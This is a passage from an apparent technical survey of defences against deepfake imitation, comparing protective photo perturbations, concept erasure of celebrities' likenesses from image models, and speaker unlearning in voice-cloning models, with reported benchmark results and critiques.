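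| Protection, after cleaning | DreamBooth, CelebA-HQ | DreamBooth, VGGFace2 | LoRA, CelebA-HQ | LoRA, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.656 | 0.592 | 0.630 | 0.580 |
| Mist | 0.669 | 0.594 | 0.646 | 0.605 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.622 | 0.572 |
| SimAC | 0.673 | 0.605 | 0.649 | 0.602 |
| AntiPure | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

AntiPure had the lowest similarity in every column, but only by 0.03 to 0.04. With DreamBooth, unaltered photographs from CelebA-HQ scored 0.69, so AntiPure lowered similarity by about 0.08. Part of that drop may come from the cleaning, which the unaltered photographs did not go through. Without cleaning, Anti-DreamBooth lowered similarity by 0.18 in Le and colleagues' test on the same collection.

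Yang and colleagues accept that AntiPure may not hide who the person is, but they argue that the visible flaws it causes in the generated image let people recognize it as fake. That would help against fraud, where the picture has to convince someone, but much less against sexual or degrading images, which can harm a person even when everyone knows they are artificial.

AntiPure also does worse than Anti-DreamBooth when the imitator cleans the photographs only lightly. With the lightest cleaning that Yang and colleagues tried, similarity was 0.60 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.64 for AntiPure. With the heaviest, it was 0.64 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.60 for AntiPure. Someone protecting photographs has to choose between the two methods without knowing how thoroughly the imitator will clean them.

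Websites often compress uploaded pictures, as they do recordings. In Park and colleagues' test, Anti-DreamBooth scored 0.40 and PhotoGuard 0.41 after JPEG compression, compared with 0.42 for compressed photographs with no protection. PDM still scored 0.12, because its training had included compressed pictures. But none of the methods, including PDM, gave meaningful protection against two stronger cleaning tools. The comparison did not include AntiPure.

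### When only some photographs are protected

As with recordings, unprotected photographs of a person often remain online. Le and colleagues measured what happens when an imitator finds a mix of protected and unprotected photographs. Using VGGFace2, they kept the total at four photographs per person and varied how many were unprotected.

| Clean photographs out of four | Facial similarity | Images with no detectable face |
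|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 7% |

One clean photograph restored a third of the lost similarity, and two restored two-thirds. With half the photographs protected, 71 percent of the generated images contained a face and similarity was only 0.10 below the unprotected level, so Le and colleagues seem generous in describing the defence as still effective. An imitator who can tell which photographs are clean can train on those alone, since four are enough for DreamBooth.

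A test on artists' styles gave a different result when half the images were protected. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports training on ten images per artist, some of them protected by a method called WaveGuard. Style similarity was 0.84 with ten clean images and 0.82 with eight, but 0.66 with five, the same as with none. Half and full protection still differed on a second measure of quality. The result may differ from the earlier one because the test used styles rather than faces, or because it used more images. In both studies, protection did little when about three-quarters or more of the images were clean.

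Processing time used to be one reason for leaving photographs unprotected. MetaCloak, a 2024 method built to withstand image processing, took 28 minutes per photograph in Park and colleagues' comparison. PDM takes about one second on a consumer graphics card, because its developers train it once and it doesn't need a new search for each picture. At that speed, an album of 500 photographs would take less than ten minutes. Le and colleagues suggest that social media companies, with legislators' support, could protect every upload, though this would protect only new pictures on those sites.

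### From Stable Diffusion to current models

Researchers still develop many of these methods on old models. *Location Matters* (November 2026) presents a protection that changes only a small fraction of a photograph's pixels and tests it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version Le and colleagues used in 2023.

Alterations computed on one early version of Stable Diffusion also work well against others. Park and colleagues computed alterations on version 1.5, then fine-tuned version 2.1 and SDXL, a larger model from 2023, on photographs of ten people. The table gives their combined score for four of the methods.

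| Protection computed on version 1.5 | Fine-tuning version 1.5 | Fine-tuning version 2.1 | Fine-tuning SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| AdvDM | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| PDM | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

On SDXL, all five older methods in the test scored slightly worse than no protection. SDXL has a different image encoder, different caption-reading networks and a different noise-prediction network, so it retains little of what the alterations targeted. PDM still lowered the score by 30 percent. Park and colleagues leave open whether any protection of this kind would work on newer designs.

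The evidence on those designs mostly concerns copying from a reference photograph, without fine-tuning. In *No Way To Steal My Face*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested InfiniteYou, a portrait generator built on FLUX.1, which uses a transformer in place of Stable Diffusion's older network design. Facial similarity was 0.67 without protection, between 0.54 and 0.64 with five earlier protections, and 0.30 with the researchers' own method, IDGuardian. They class InfiniteYou as a training-based method, but it takes the face from a reference photograph at the time of use, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning. In their test of DreamBooth, similarity fell from 0.525 without protection to 0.336 with IDGuardian and 0.337 with the much older AdvDM.

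Fine-tuning is also becoming less necessary. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, note that current open-weight editors such as FLUX.2 can place a person from a single photograph in a new scene. They used FLUX.2 to compute alterations that scatter the model's attention so that it cannot pick out details of the photograph. Across 300 editing tasks, the alterations reduced the model's editing success rate from 81 to 3.3 percent. The same altered photographs held the rate to 6 percent or less on four related models, including one fine-tuned on a painter's style.

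Developers can therefore rebuild protection for a current model, and it can survive some later changes to that model. Ordinary image processing remains a problem. When Grebe and colleagues tested a hardened version with compression and resizing that imitate a social media upload, edits succeeded at 55 percent of the rate for unprotected images. *BlurGuard* (2025) also reports protections computed for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, but against editing rather than fine-tuning. None of these studies fine-tuned a FLUX model on protected photographs of a person, so it is unknown how well a rebuilt protection would prevent this.

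### Putting the protection in the weights

As with voice models, people who hold an image model's weights can retrain it to cope with perturbations. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) conclude in *Beyond User-Side Defenses* that altered photographs offer limited guarantees in that situation. They explore having the developer train the encoder and part of the decoder, before releasing the weights, to turn any photograph carrying a known perturbation into a meaningless pattern.

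On its own, this training had an effect that lasted no longer than the photographs' own protection. Further fine-tuning removed the effect within a single pass over 73 pictures. When Kang and colleagues simulated long removal attempts during training, the protection still worked after 20 passes, though the model reproduced ordinary pictures less accurately. They tested it on artworks and against only one kind of removal, and they call the gain "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". The protection also depends on the developer never having released an unprotected version of the same weights, which rules out every open-weight model already in circulation.

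## Erasing a person's likeness from an image model

To stop an image model from reproducing someone, a developer can delete that person's pictures from the training data and retrain the model. *MACE* (Lu, Wang et al., 2024) reports that retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 hours on data-centre graphics processors. Concept erasure instead edits the finished model so that a prompt containing the person's name produces someone else, and the fastest methods take a few seconds. Unlike altering photographs, it also deals with what a model has already learned from pictures online.

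### From a name to a face

Bill Clinton is one of the people whom Lu and colleagues erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. When a user of the unedited model types "Bill Clinton walking", a text encoder turns each word into an embedding e, which reflects both the word and its context. The network that predicts noise contains cross-attention layers, which connect the words to the picture. Each layer multiplies every embedding by two weight matrices:

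k = W_k e and v = W_v e

The key k determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and the value v determines what it adds there. In the early steps of generation, the model forms a rough outline that could become almost anyone. In later steps, the keys and values for "Bill Clinton" steer the details towards his face.

Erasing the name alone may not be enough, because the text encoder mixes information between words. In a prompt that describes Clinton walking, the embedding of "walking" also carries a trace of Clinton. Lu and colleagues showed, using a puppy as the subject, that such traces can be enough to make the model draw the subject without the word itself.

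### Training the model away from a person

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method from 2023, fine-tunes the model. It keeps the original weights θ as a fixed reference and trains a copy θ′ to reduce the loss

‖ε_θ′(x_t, t, c) − [ε_θ(x_t, t) − η(ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t))]‖²

Here c is a prompt naming the person, and ε_θ(x_t, t) is the original model's noise prediction without a prompt. The difference in round brackets is the effect of the name on the prediction. ESD trains the copy to predict noise as if the name had the opposite effect, scaled by η. After training, the prompt "Bill Clinton" steers the picture away from his face.

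Other methods in this family train the model to produce a substitute. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model so that its prediction for "Barack Obama" matches the original model's prediction for "a man". A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the model's predictions for prompts that should keep working. This kind of training usually takes thousands of steps, because it has to cover many noise levels.

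A model steered away from a person's face may draw no face at all, rather than a different one. This happened in many of the pictures produced after Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with ESD.

### Calculating the new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. It changes only W_k and W_v, and calculates their new values directly. Let eᵢ be the embedding of a name to erase, aᵢ the embedding of a substitute such as "a celebrity", and pⱼ the embedding of something to keep. For each matrix W, UCE finds the W′ that minimizes

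Σᵢ ‖W′eᵢ − Waᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ‖²

This is a least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives the solution

W′ = (Σᵢ Waᵢeᵢᵀ + Σⱼ Wpⱼpⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

After the edit, "Bill Clinton" produces roughly the keys and values that "a celebrity" produced before, so the model draws a generic famous person. The text encoder still encodes Clinton's name differently from other names, and the edit leaves the rest of the noise-predicting network unchanged.

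The solution is a compromise between the two sums. The embeddings of "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray" have much in common, so a matrix that redirects one tends to shift the other. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of compromise always leaves some error in what the model should keep, and that the errors build up as the list of erased people grows.

SPEED allows only changes that have no effect on the embeddings it must preserve. It does this by restricting the change to the null space of those embeddings, the set of directions in which they have no component. If the embeddings have d dimensions and the preserved ones span r of them, the edit has d − r dimensions left to work in. A long list of people to preserve can leave almost none. SPEED therefore protects only the names that the edit would disturb more than average, along with slight variations on them.

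### Erasing a hundred people at once

MACE (mass concept erasure) combines calculation with fine-tuning. It first removes the traces of Clinton from the other words in a prompt. A least-squares calculation like UCE's gives "walking" in "Bill Clinton walking" the keys and values it would have in "a person walking". This stage does not target the name's own embedding, which limits the effect on other people called Bill.

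MACE then trains a small LoRA adapter for each person. For Clinton, the original model generates eight pictures of him and a separate program outlines him in each one. Training reduces

Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is a map of how strongly his name influences each part of the picture, and M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. The name therefore loses its influence over the area where his face and body would appear. Training concentrates on the later steps of generation, when a picture of Bill Clinton has begun to differ from one of Bill Murray. Finally, another least-squares calculation merges all the adapters into a single set of weights.

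Both the emphasis on later steps and the method of merging adapters help preserve the likenesses of people who weren't erased. After Lu and colleagues erased 100 people with the full method, 85 percent of images of the people they wanted to keep were still recognizable. Without the emphasis on later steps, the figure was 62 percent. When they also merged the adapters by simple averaging, it fell to 32 percent.

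### The celebrity benchmark

Those percentages come from a test that Lu and colleagues designed and later studies adopted. They chose 200 celebrities whom the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source face classifier, almost always recognized in portraits generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. One hundred are candidates for erasure, and the model should still be able to portray the other hundred. Researchers erase 1, 5, 10 or all 100 candidates, generate portraits of both groups and count how often the detector's top prediction is the person named in the prompt.

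If A_e is the recognition rate for erased people and A_k the rate for kept people, the overall score is

H = 2 / (1/(1 − A_e) + 1/A_k)

This harmonic mean is low if either erasure or preservation fails. The benchmark also checks for wider damage with pictures generated from everyday captions.

Li and colleagues ran the benchmark on several methods. Each cell below gives the percentage of images recognized for erased people, then for kept people.

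| Method | 10 people erased | 50 people erased | 100 people erased | Time to erase 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.0 / 89.7 | 93.1 / 89.7 | 90.2 / 89.7 | – |
| UCE | 0.2 / 71.2 | 0.0 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 20.9 | 2 seconds |
| MACE | 1.6 / 87.7 | 3.4 / 84.3 | 4.8 / 80.2 | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 1.8 / 89.1 | 3.5 / 88.5 | 5.9 / 85.5 | 5 seconds |

When UCE erased 100 people, none of them remained recognizable, but it also ruined most portraits of the people it was supposed to keep. A standard score for how well pictures match everyday captions fell from 26.5 to 13.5. SPEED did much less damage, though about one image in 17 still showed an erased person. None of these tests went beyond 100 people, and Lu and colleagues warn that the decline they saw between 10 and 100 could become a problem with thousands. A registry of people who refuse replication could easily reach that size.

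A low recognition rate can also be misleading. The detector counts an erasure as successful if the picture contains no face, and Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, found that such pictures account for part of the success of several methods. The detector also recognizes only celebrities, so a developer erasing anyone else's likeness would need another test.

TEA fine-tunes only the text encoder. It pairs each prompt that names a person with prompts that describe the same scene without that person. A second network learns to distinguish the embeddings of the two kinds of prompt, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A penalty keeps the embeddings of the prompts without the person close to their original values. After TEA erased ten celebrities, less than 1 percent of their images were recognizable. For the celebrities it was meant to keep, the rate was 82.6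 percent, down from 89.8 percent in the unedited model. Another method, GLoCE, preserved the kept celebrities better but left 5.2 percent of images of erased people recognizable.

Prompts can also evoke a person without naming them, as in Pham and colleagues' example, "the first Black U.S. president". They tried to make erasure less dependent on the exact name by training on varied prompts, such as the person waving or smiling. A vision-language model then rated the resemblance between generated faces and the real people from 0 to 100. With ten celebrities erased by ESD, varied prompts lowered the average score for erased people from 11.8 to 5.5 and raised it for kept people from 31.7 to 46.2. A related change to UCE lowered both averages, from 4.5 to 2.8 for erased people and from 31.4 to 24.4 for kept people.

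### Damage to similar people

An average over 100 kept celebrities can hide serious damage to the model's images of the few who are most like the erased person. Two methods from 2026 try to prevent this damage while the model is generating a picture, without changing its weights.

CARE, which Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, introduced, works on the values in the cross-attention layers. An earlier method, AdaVD, records the value t that the erased person's name produces and subtracts the part of each prompt's values that points in the same direction. But t also contains features common to all faces, so subtracting it can alter other people. CARE instead subtracts along the direction

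d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where the rows of B are the values for M other names, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that lie along directions prominent in those names. A smaller γ protects other people more, and a very large one turns CARE back into AdaVD.

Upman and colleagues used FID to measure how much erasing one person changed the model's images of other people. FID is a distance between two collections of images, and it is lower when the collections are more alike. The table shows the results for two erased people.

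| Erased person | Other person | MACE | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | Marilyn Monroe | 74.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Bruce Lee | Tom Cruise | 71.2 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | 73.5 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Melania Trump | Tom Cruise | 71.1 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

CARE usually did the least damage, but it disturbed Anne Hathaway's images slightly more than AdaVD did when Melania Trump was the target. Upman and colleagues attribute this to features that Trump's likeness shares with the faces to be kept. They also found that protecting similar people can make erasure less effective. In the unedited model, the match between Bruce Lee's name and the resulting pictures was 30.8. Erasure lowered it to 17.2 when B was chosen without reference to him, but only to 22.9 when B contained names related to him.

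Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, looked specifically at related people, for example whether erasing Barack Obama damages images of Joe Biden. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates the text encoder's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds the features that distinguish prompts naming Obama from prompts naming other people, and combines them into a direction d of length 1. For each word, with features z, it computes

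α = max((z − μ) · d, 0)

where μ is the average for prompts about other people. At full strength, it then subtracts αd. A word that does not point towards Obama has an α of zero and stays as it was.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with eight erased people and 4,000 prompts, Shivam and colleagues' method balanced erasure and preservation better than six others, including ESD and UCE, according to a score they devised themselves. They designed the method for hosted services and state that it does not resist tampering by users who control the software. CARE has the same weakness because it is not part of the model's weights.

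### How erased people come back

ESD, UCE and MACE change the weights, so their edits remain in every downloaded copy. But fine-tuning a copy, even for an innocent purpose, may undo them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase the benchmark's 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures that showed none of the erased people, only ten other celebrities, including Amy Winehouse, George Takei and Kristen Stewart. They used LoRA for every method except UCE, for which they trained all the weights.

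The table shows how often the GIPHY detector recognized the erased celebrities, averaged over three runs.

| Method | How it edits the model | After erasure | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Fine-tuning away from the name | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | Similar fine-tuning | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning the weights most involved in the concept | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | Fine-tuning the weights most involved in the concept | 7.5% | 89.3% |
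| EraseDiff | Fine-tuning with one optimization inside another | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | Calculation and LoRA | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | Calculation only | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning reversed ESD's erasure almost completely. SDD had never worked well at this scale, so its high final figure is weaker evidence of fine-tuning's effect. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, recognition rose from 29 to 93 percent for ESD and from 80 to 93 percent for SDD, but again stayed at 0.4 percent or below for UCE.

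Much less training was enough to make some erased people recognizable again. When Suriyakumar and colleagues erased ten celebrities with MACE and then fine-tuned the model on only 50 pictures, the detector recognized the erased people 16 percent of the time. After 20 training steps on 250 pictures, it recognized them 12 percent of the time. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, only 1.6 percent of images were recognizable after MACE erased ten people.

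Although Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the fine-tuning pictures as unrelated to the erased people, every picture showed a celebrity. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recover a face without being trained on it again, but not that training on landscapes or product photographs would have the same effect. The results also varied by subject. After the team erased Iron Man and fine-tuned the model on other fictional characters, recognition reached at most 37 percent with any of the seven methods.

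Even so, training on other people's faces is an ordinary use of an open-weight model. Someone who fine-tunes one for portraits could unknowingly restore a person whom the developer had agreed to erase. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer or the person who fine-tuned the model would then be responsible.

### Blocked or removed

The erased faces probably return because erasure blocks the link from a name to a likeness but leaves the likeness in the weights. The best evidence is that these faces were absent from the fine-tuning pictures. Twenty steps of training on other people can't teach a model what an erased actor looks like, so the information must have survived the edit.

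Pham and colleagues draw a similar distinction between steering a model away from a concept and destroying the concept. They tested how well AP, a relative of ESD, erased the likenesses of ten celebrities. An attack that did not retrain the edited model raised the resemblance score from 13.6 to 39.6. Using varied prompts with AP made the erasure more thorough and the likenesses harder to recover, but the attack still raised the score from 6.1 to 14.9.

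This explanation doesn't fit UCE well, because UCE only redirects names and its edits should be easy to undo, yet fine-tuning restored almost none of the erased people. Damage to the model may be part of the reason, since UCE spoiled most portraits in Li and colleagues' test with 100 people. But Suriyakumar and colleagues also used UCE to erase five and ten celebrities, and recognition after fine-tuning stayed below 1 percent. Li and colleagues found that with ten people erased, 71 percent of images of kept people were still recognizable, so general damage is unlikely to be the whole reason.

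Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE holds up better because it maps the person's name directly to a substitute, while MACE's calculation changes the surrounding words. Another possibility is that training on ten other names does little to change what the model maps "Bill Clinton" to. His likeness could then still be in the weights, even if ordinary fine-tuning does not bring it back. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, found that concepts erased with UCE or ESD often reappeared in considerable detail after minimal further training. UCE's resistance to accidental recovery is therefore not good evidence that it has removed the likeness.

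Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical account, based on a simplified linear model. Let C be the set of directions that represented the erased concept, and S the set of directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. They assume that erasure was perfect, so the weights have no component left in C. If G is the gradient that drives fine-tuning, the part of it that lies in C satisfies

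‖P_C G‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α_t) √γ

where P_C picks out the part in C, α_t is smaller at higher noise levels, and γ measures the smallest overlap between any direction in S and the set C. They conclude that some return is inevitable whenever S and C overlap at all.

The inequality does not support such a strong conclusion. The smallest overlap is above zero only if every direction in S has some component in C, which is stricter than requiring some overlap between S and C. The inequality also gives the size of the push but doesn't show that the push would rebuild the right face. The model's starting assumption is that nothing of the concept remained, so it can't help determine whether real erasure leaves a likeness behind. The experiments are much stronger evidence on that question.

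Some researchers try to train weights to resist later fine-tuning. Farashah and colleagues leave open whether TEA would withstand an attempt to reteach the model an erased concept.

Nearly all the tests on people used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.1. Farashah and colleagues also applied TEA to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer transformer model, but only to erase nudity and artists' styles. Little is therefore known about how well erased people stay erased in current image models.

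### Users who supply photographs

No form of concept erasure can stop a user who supplies photographs of the person. DreamBooth and editors such as FLUX.2 take the face from the photographs, so they need neither the blocked name nor a model that could already reproduce the person's likeness.

Better erasure methods don't prevent a model from learning a face from photographs. The celebrity benchmark gives higher scores to methods that preserve a model's ability to draw everyone else, and that general ability to draw faces lets the model learn a new one. A method that removed this ability would make the model useless for pictures of people.

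Erasure is most relevant to people famous enough that a model can generate their likeness from their name, and these people usually have plenty of photographs online. For most private people, there is probably little to erase. Erasure also has no effect on copies released before the edit. Anyone who has the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 can still generate images of Bill Clinton by typing his name.

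## Making a speech model refuse a particular voice

Speaker unlearning changes a speech model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer imitates a chosen person. A zero-shot cloning model takes the voice from a reference recording, so unlearning can't work by breaking the link between a name and a likeness, which is mostly how a face is erased from an image model.

### Removing a speaker from the training data

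Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, measured how well a model can still copy people's voices when the only safeguard is deleting their recordings from its training data. They trained VoiceBox, a zero-shot model designed at Meta, on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 people. They then removed all recordings of ten of those people and trained a new model from scratch. Given three seconds of reference speech, the original model copied the ten voices with an average speaker similarity of 0.708, and the retrained model reached 0.687.

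That drop of 0.021 is less than half of Saygili and colleagues' threshold for a meaningful difference. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, found an even smaller change in F5-TTS, an open-weight model. After 52 hours of further training on everyone except ten chosen speakers, similarity to those ten fell from 0.657 to 0.656. This is a weaker test because the model had already trained on the ten, but its result is consistent with the earlier one.

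These models learn from thousands of voices how to continue speaking in whatever voice they are given, so removing ten voices from the training data barely affects this general skill. To stop a model from imitating someone, a developer has to make that person an exception, and the methods for doing so need at least one recording of that person's voice.

### Training towards random voices

VoiceBox learns to generate a hidden part of a recording from the text y and the remaining audio r. To clone a voice, a user supplies a reference recording as r and a new sentence as the text of the hidden part.

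Generation starts from random noise x₀ and moves in small steps towards finished speech x₁. Leaving out a very small constant, a point on the way at time t is

w = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

and the direction of travel is x₁ − x₀. The network v, with weights θ, learns to predict that direction by reducing

‖(x₁ − x₀) − v_θ(w, y, r)‖²

averaged over many recordings, starting points and times.

Kim and colleagues' method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), keeps this loss but changes the target for anyone who has refused. It uses two copies of the model. The "teacher" is the original, which stays fixed, and the other copy is the one being retrained. For each training example from a refused speaker:

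1. The software gives the teacher only the text. Without a reference, the teacher speaks it in a voice that depends on the starting noise, so the voice differs each time. Call this speech x̄.
2. It gives the other copy the same text together with the refused speaker's recording r_f.
3. It trains that copy to produce x̄, as if the recording had not been there.

The loss for these examples is therefore

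L_refused = ‖(x̄ − x₀) − v_θ(w̄, y, r_f)‖², with w̄ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x̄

Everyone else's recordings keep the ordinary loss, L_others, so that the model goes on copying them. The two combine as

L = λ L_others + (1 − λ) L_refused

with λ set to 0.2. Refused speakers supply about a fifth of the training examples.

The target has to be random because a user could undo a consistent disguise. If the model always shifted the pitch of a refused voice, for example, the user could shift it back. Kim and colleagues checked for such patterns with a score that equals 1 when a model's voices are as random as those the original model produces without a reference. TGU scored 0.871, but the original model scored 0.846 even though it copies the speaker faithfully, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

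The teacher is also useful because training needs someone else speaking the same text with the same timing, and such pairs of recordings don't exist. A simpler method from the same paper, Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), avoids the need for these pairs by joining a refused speaker's recording to another person's and training the model to generate the second part in that other person's voice. Kim and colleagues also tried two older techniques. One reverses ordinary training on the refused speakers' recordings, and the other pushes the model's output for them as far as possible from the original model's.

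| Method | Similarity, refused speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word error rate, refused speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retraining without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Reversed training | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Pushing output away from the original | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

Pushing the output away from the target voice reduced similarity mainly by turning the speech into noise, which raised the word error rate. TGU kept the speech intelligible and left other people's voices nearly intact.

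### How low is low enough

For comparison, Kim and colleagues scored 100 pairs of genuine recordings from the same speaker and 100 pairs from different speakers. The same-speaker pairs averaged 0.66, with half between 0.57 and 0.76. The different-speaker pairs averaged 0.09, with half between 0.02 and 0.17. TGU's output scores 0.169, so it resembles the refused person about as much as a fairly similar stranger's voice does.

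Twenty-five people rated how similar the generated voice sounded to the reference voice on a scale from 1 to 5. For refused speakers, the average rating fell from 4.44 with the original model to 1.28 with TGU.

*Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives limits for the two ranges. Outliers aside, different speakers scored up to 0.32 and the same speaker scored no lower than 0.46. Scores between these limits are ambiguous, but the researchers count unlearning as failed at any score above 0.32.

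### Steering the voice during generation

TruS, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, changes the activations of F5-TTS (the numbers that pass between its layers) while the model generates speech. It does not change the model's weights.

Before anyone makes a request, the software runs recordings of 30 people who have not refused through the model. It averages their activations at each layer and each step of generation, which gives an "average voice" P. When someone asks for a clone of a refused speaker, it takes the activation X at the same layer and step and computes the steering vector

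S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

This has length 1 and points from the average voice towards the refused one. The software then replaces X with

X′ = X − α(X · S)S

The term (X · S)S is the part of the activation along S. Setting α = 1 would remove exactly that part. Lee and colleagues use α = 1.2, which makes X′ · S = −0.2(X · S) and so leaves a small component in the opposite direction. The formula does not change anything perpendicular to S, which they hope includes the words and the emotion.

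TruS skips layers where the refused voice is already close to the average voice. In the rest, it steers only at steps where the two differ more than usual. Steering every layer lowered similarity only slightly more, from 0.477 to 0.462, and raised the word error rate from 3.3 to 3.7 percent.

TruS needs no training and only one recording of the person, so a provider could honour a refusal the day it arrives. For ten refused speakers from the training data, it lowered the output's similarity to the speaker's voice from 0.657 to 0.477. For ten speakers outside the training data, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488, while the word error rate rose from 2.0 to 3.3 percent. On acted emotional speech, the emotional match between reference and output fell only slightly, from 0.732 to 0.723.

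By the limits above, though, 0.477 and 0.488 are not refusals, because both lie just inside the range for two genuine recordings of the same person. That comparison assumes that Lee and colleagues scored voices in the same way as the VoiceBox studies, and scores can vary widely between recognition models. *CLEAR* (2025), for example, gives F5-TTS a similarity of 0.66 with one model and 0.958 with another. The assumption is probably sound, because Lee and colleagues report 0.678 for unmodified F5-TTS on a standard set of audiobook recordings. That is close to the lower of those figures and to the 0.664 that *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) reports on another test set with a recognition model of the same family as the VoiceBox studies'. Lee and colleagues relied on automatic measures, so it is still unclear whether acquaintances would recognize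 a steered voice.

### Conflicting results for Teacher-Guided Unlearning

Lee and colleagues rebuilt TGU on F5-TTS using the original code and got a much worse result than its inventors did. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, adapted TGU to StyleTTS2, another open-weight model, and also found it weak. They used a recognition model that generally gives much higher scores, so the last row of the table can't be compared directly with the others.

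| Model | Refused speakers in the test | Similarity, refused speakers | Similarity, other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox (Kim and colleagues) | 10 | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| F5-TTS (Lee and colleagues) | 10 | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| StyleTTS2 (Lertpetchpun and colleagues) | 1 | 0.88 → 0.77 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

As a reference point, Lertpetchpun and colleagues replaced the refused speaker's recording with somebody else's before cloning, which gave a similarity to the refused speaker of 0.63. TGU lowered similarity a little under half of the way from that of a faithful copy to that of a different person. With 100 refused speakers, it made no useful distinction between them and everyone else, as similarity was 0.78 for the refused speakers and 0.79 for the others. Their strongest variant, which also penalizes closeness to refused voices, lowered similarity to 0.48 for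 one speaker, but the word error rate for that speaker's clones rose to 7.9 percent.

The F5-TTS result is puzzling because it is worse on both counts. A different balance between refusing some voices and preserving others should have worsened only one of the two figures. The method may suit F5-TTS badly, or it may have needed settings that Lee and colleagues did not find in 430 hours of training on two graphics processors. The StyleTTS2 version isn't an exact copy of TGU either, because it retrains only one component and its teacher imitates a randomly chosen other speaker instead of working from text alone.

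The evidence suggests that TGU can handle people outside the training data, although Lee and colleagues write that it cannot. When Kim and colleagues applied it to a speaker whom VoiceBox had not trained on, similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186, while similarity for other voices was 0.630. In Lertpetchpun and colleagues' tests, people outside the training data were easier to suppress. Similarity for one of them fell from 0.85 to 0.64, compared with 0.61 for a substituted recording. The loss does not require the refused person to have been in the original data. The developer only needs enough of their speech to train on, which people who refuse may not want to provide.

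As Lee and colleagues note, TGU needs a new training run for each new request. Its strong result has also been shown only on VoiceBox. Kim, Kang and colleagues reproduced it, with a similarity of 0.164 for one speaker, but their team overlaps with the original one. Meta has not released VoiceBox's weights, and both teams trained their own versions. TGU has worked poorly on the two models in these tests that anyone can download.

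### Requests that arrive one at a time

People may refuse the use of their voices at different times, so a model may have to unlearn speakers one after another. When Kim, Kang and colleagues used TGU this way, the model began to reproduce earlier speakers' voices again. Similarity to the first speaker fell from 0.721 in the original model to 0.164 after unlearning, then rose to 0.612 after the model unlearned a second speaker. After it unlearned a third, similarity to the second rose to 0.546.

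The loss is the likely cause. During the second round, L_others trains the model to copy whoever is in the reference, and L_refused makes an exception only for the new speaker. Neither term maintains the first exception, so the model's general ability to copy unfamiliar voices extends to the first speaker again.

A developer could avoid this by training on all refused speakers together each time, but that means keeping the recordings of everyone who asked for deletion. Training also takes longer with every request, and by the third request it took 87.5 hours on two data-centre processors.

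Kim, Kang and colleagues' alternative, CORTIS, discards each person's recordings once it has dealt with them. It trains only the 30 percent of weights that matter most for the new speaker relative to earlier ones and to ordinary use. It also stores the main directions in which earlier rounds moved the weights, as the columns of a matrix U, and corrects every new change δ to

δ − UUᵀδ

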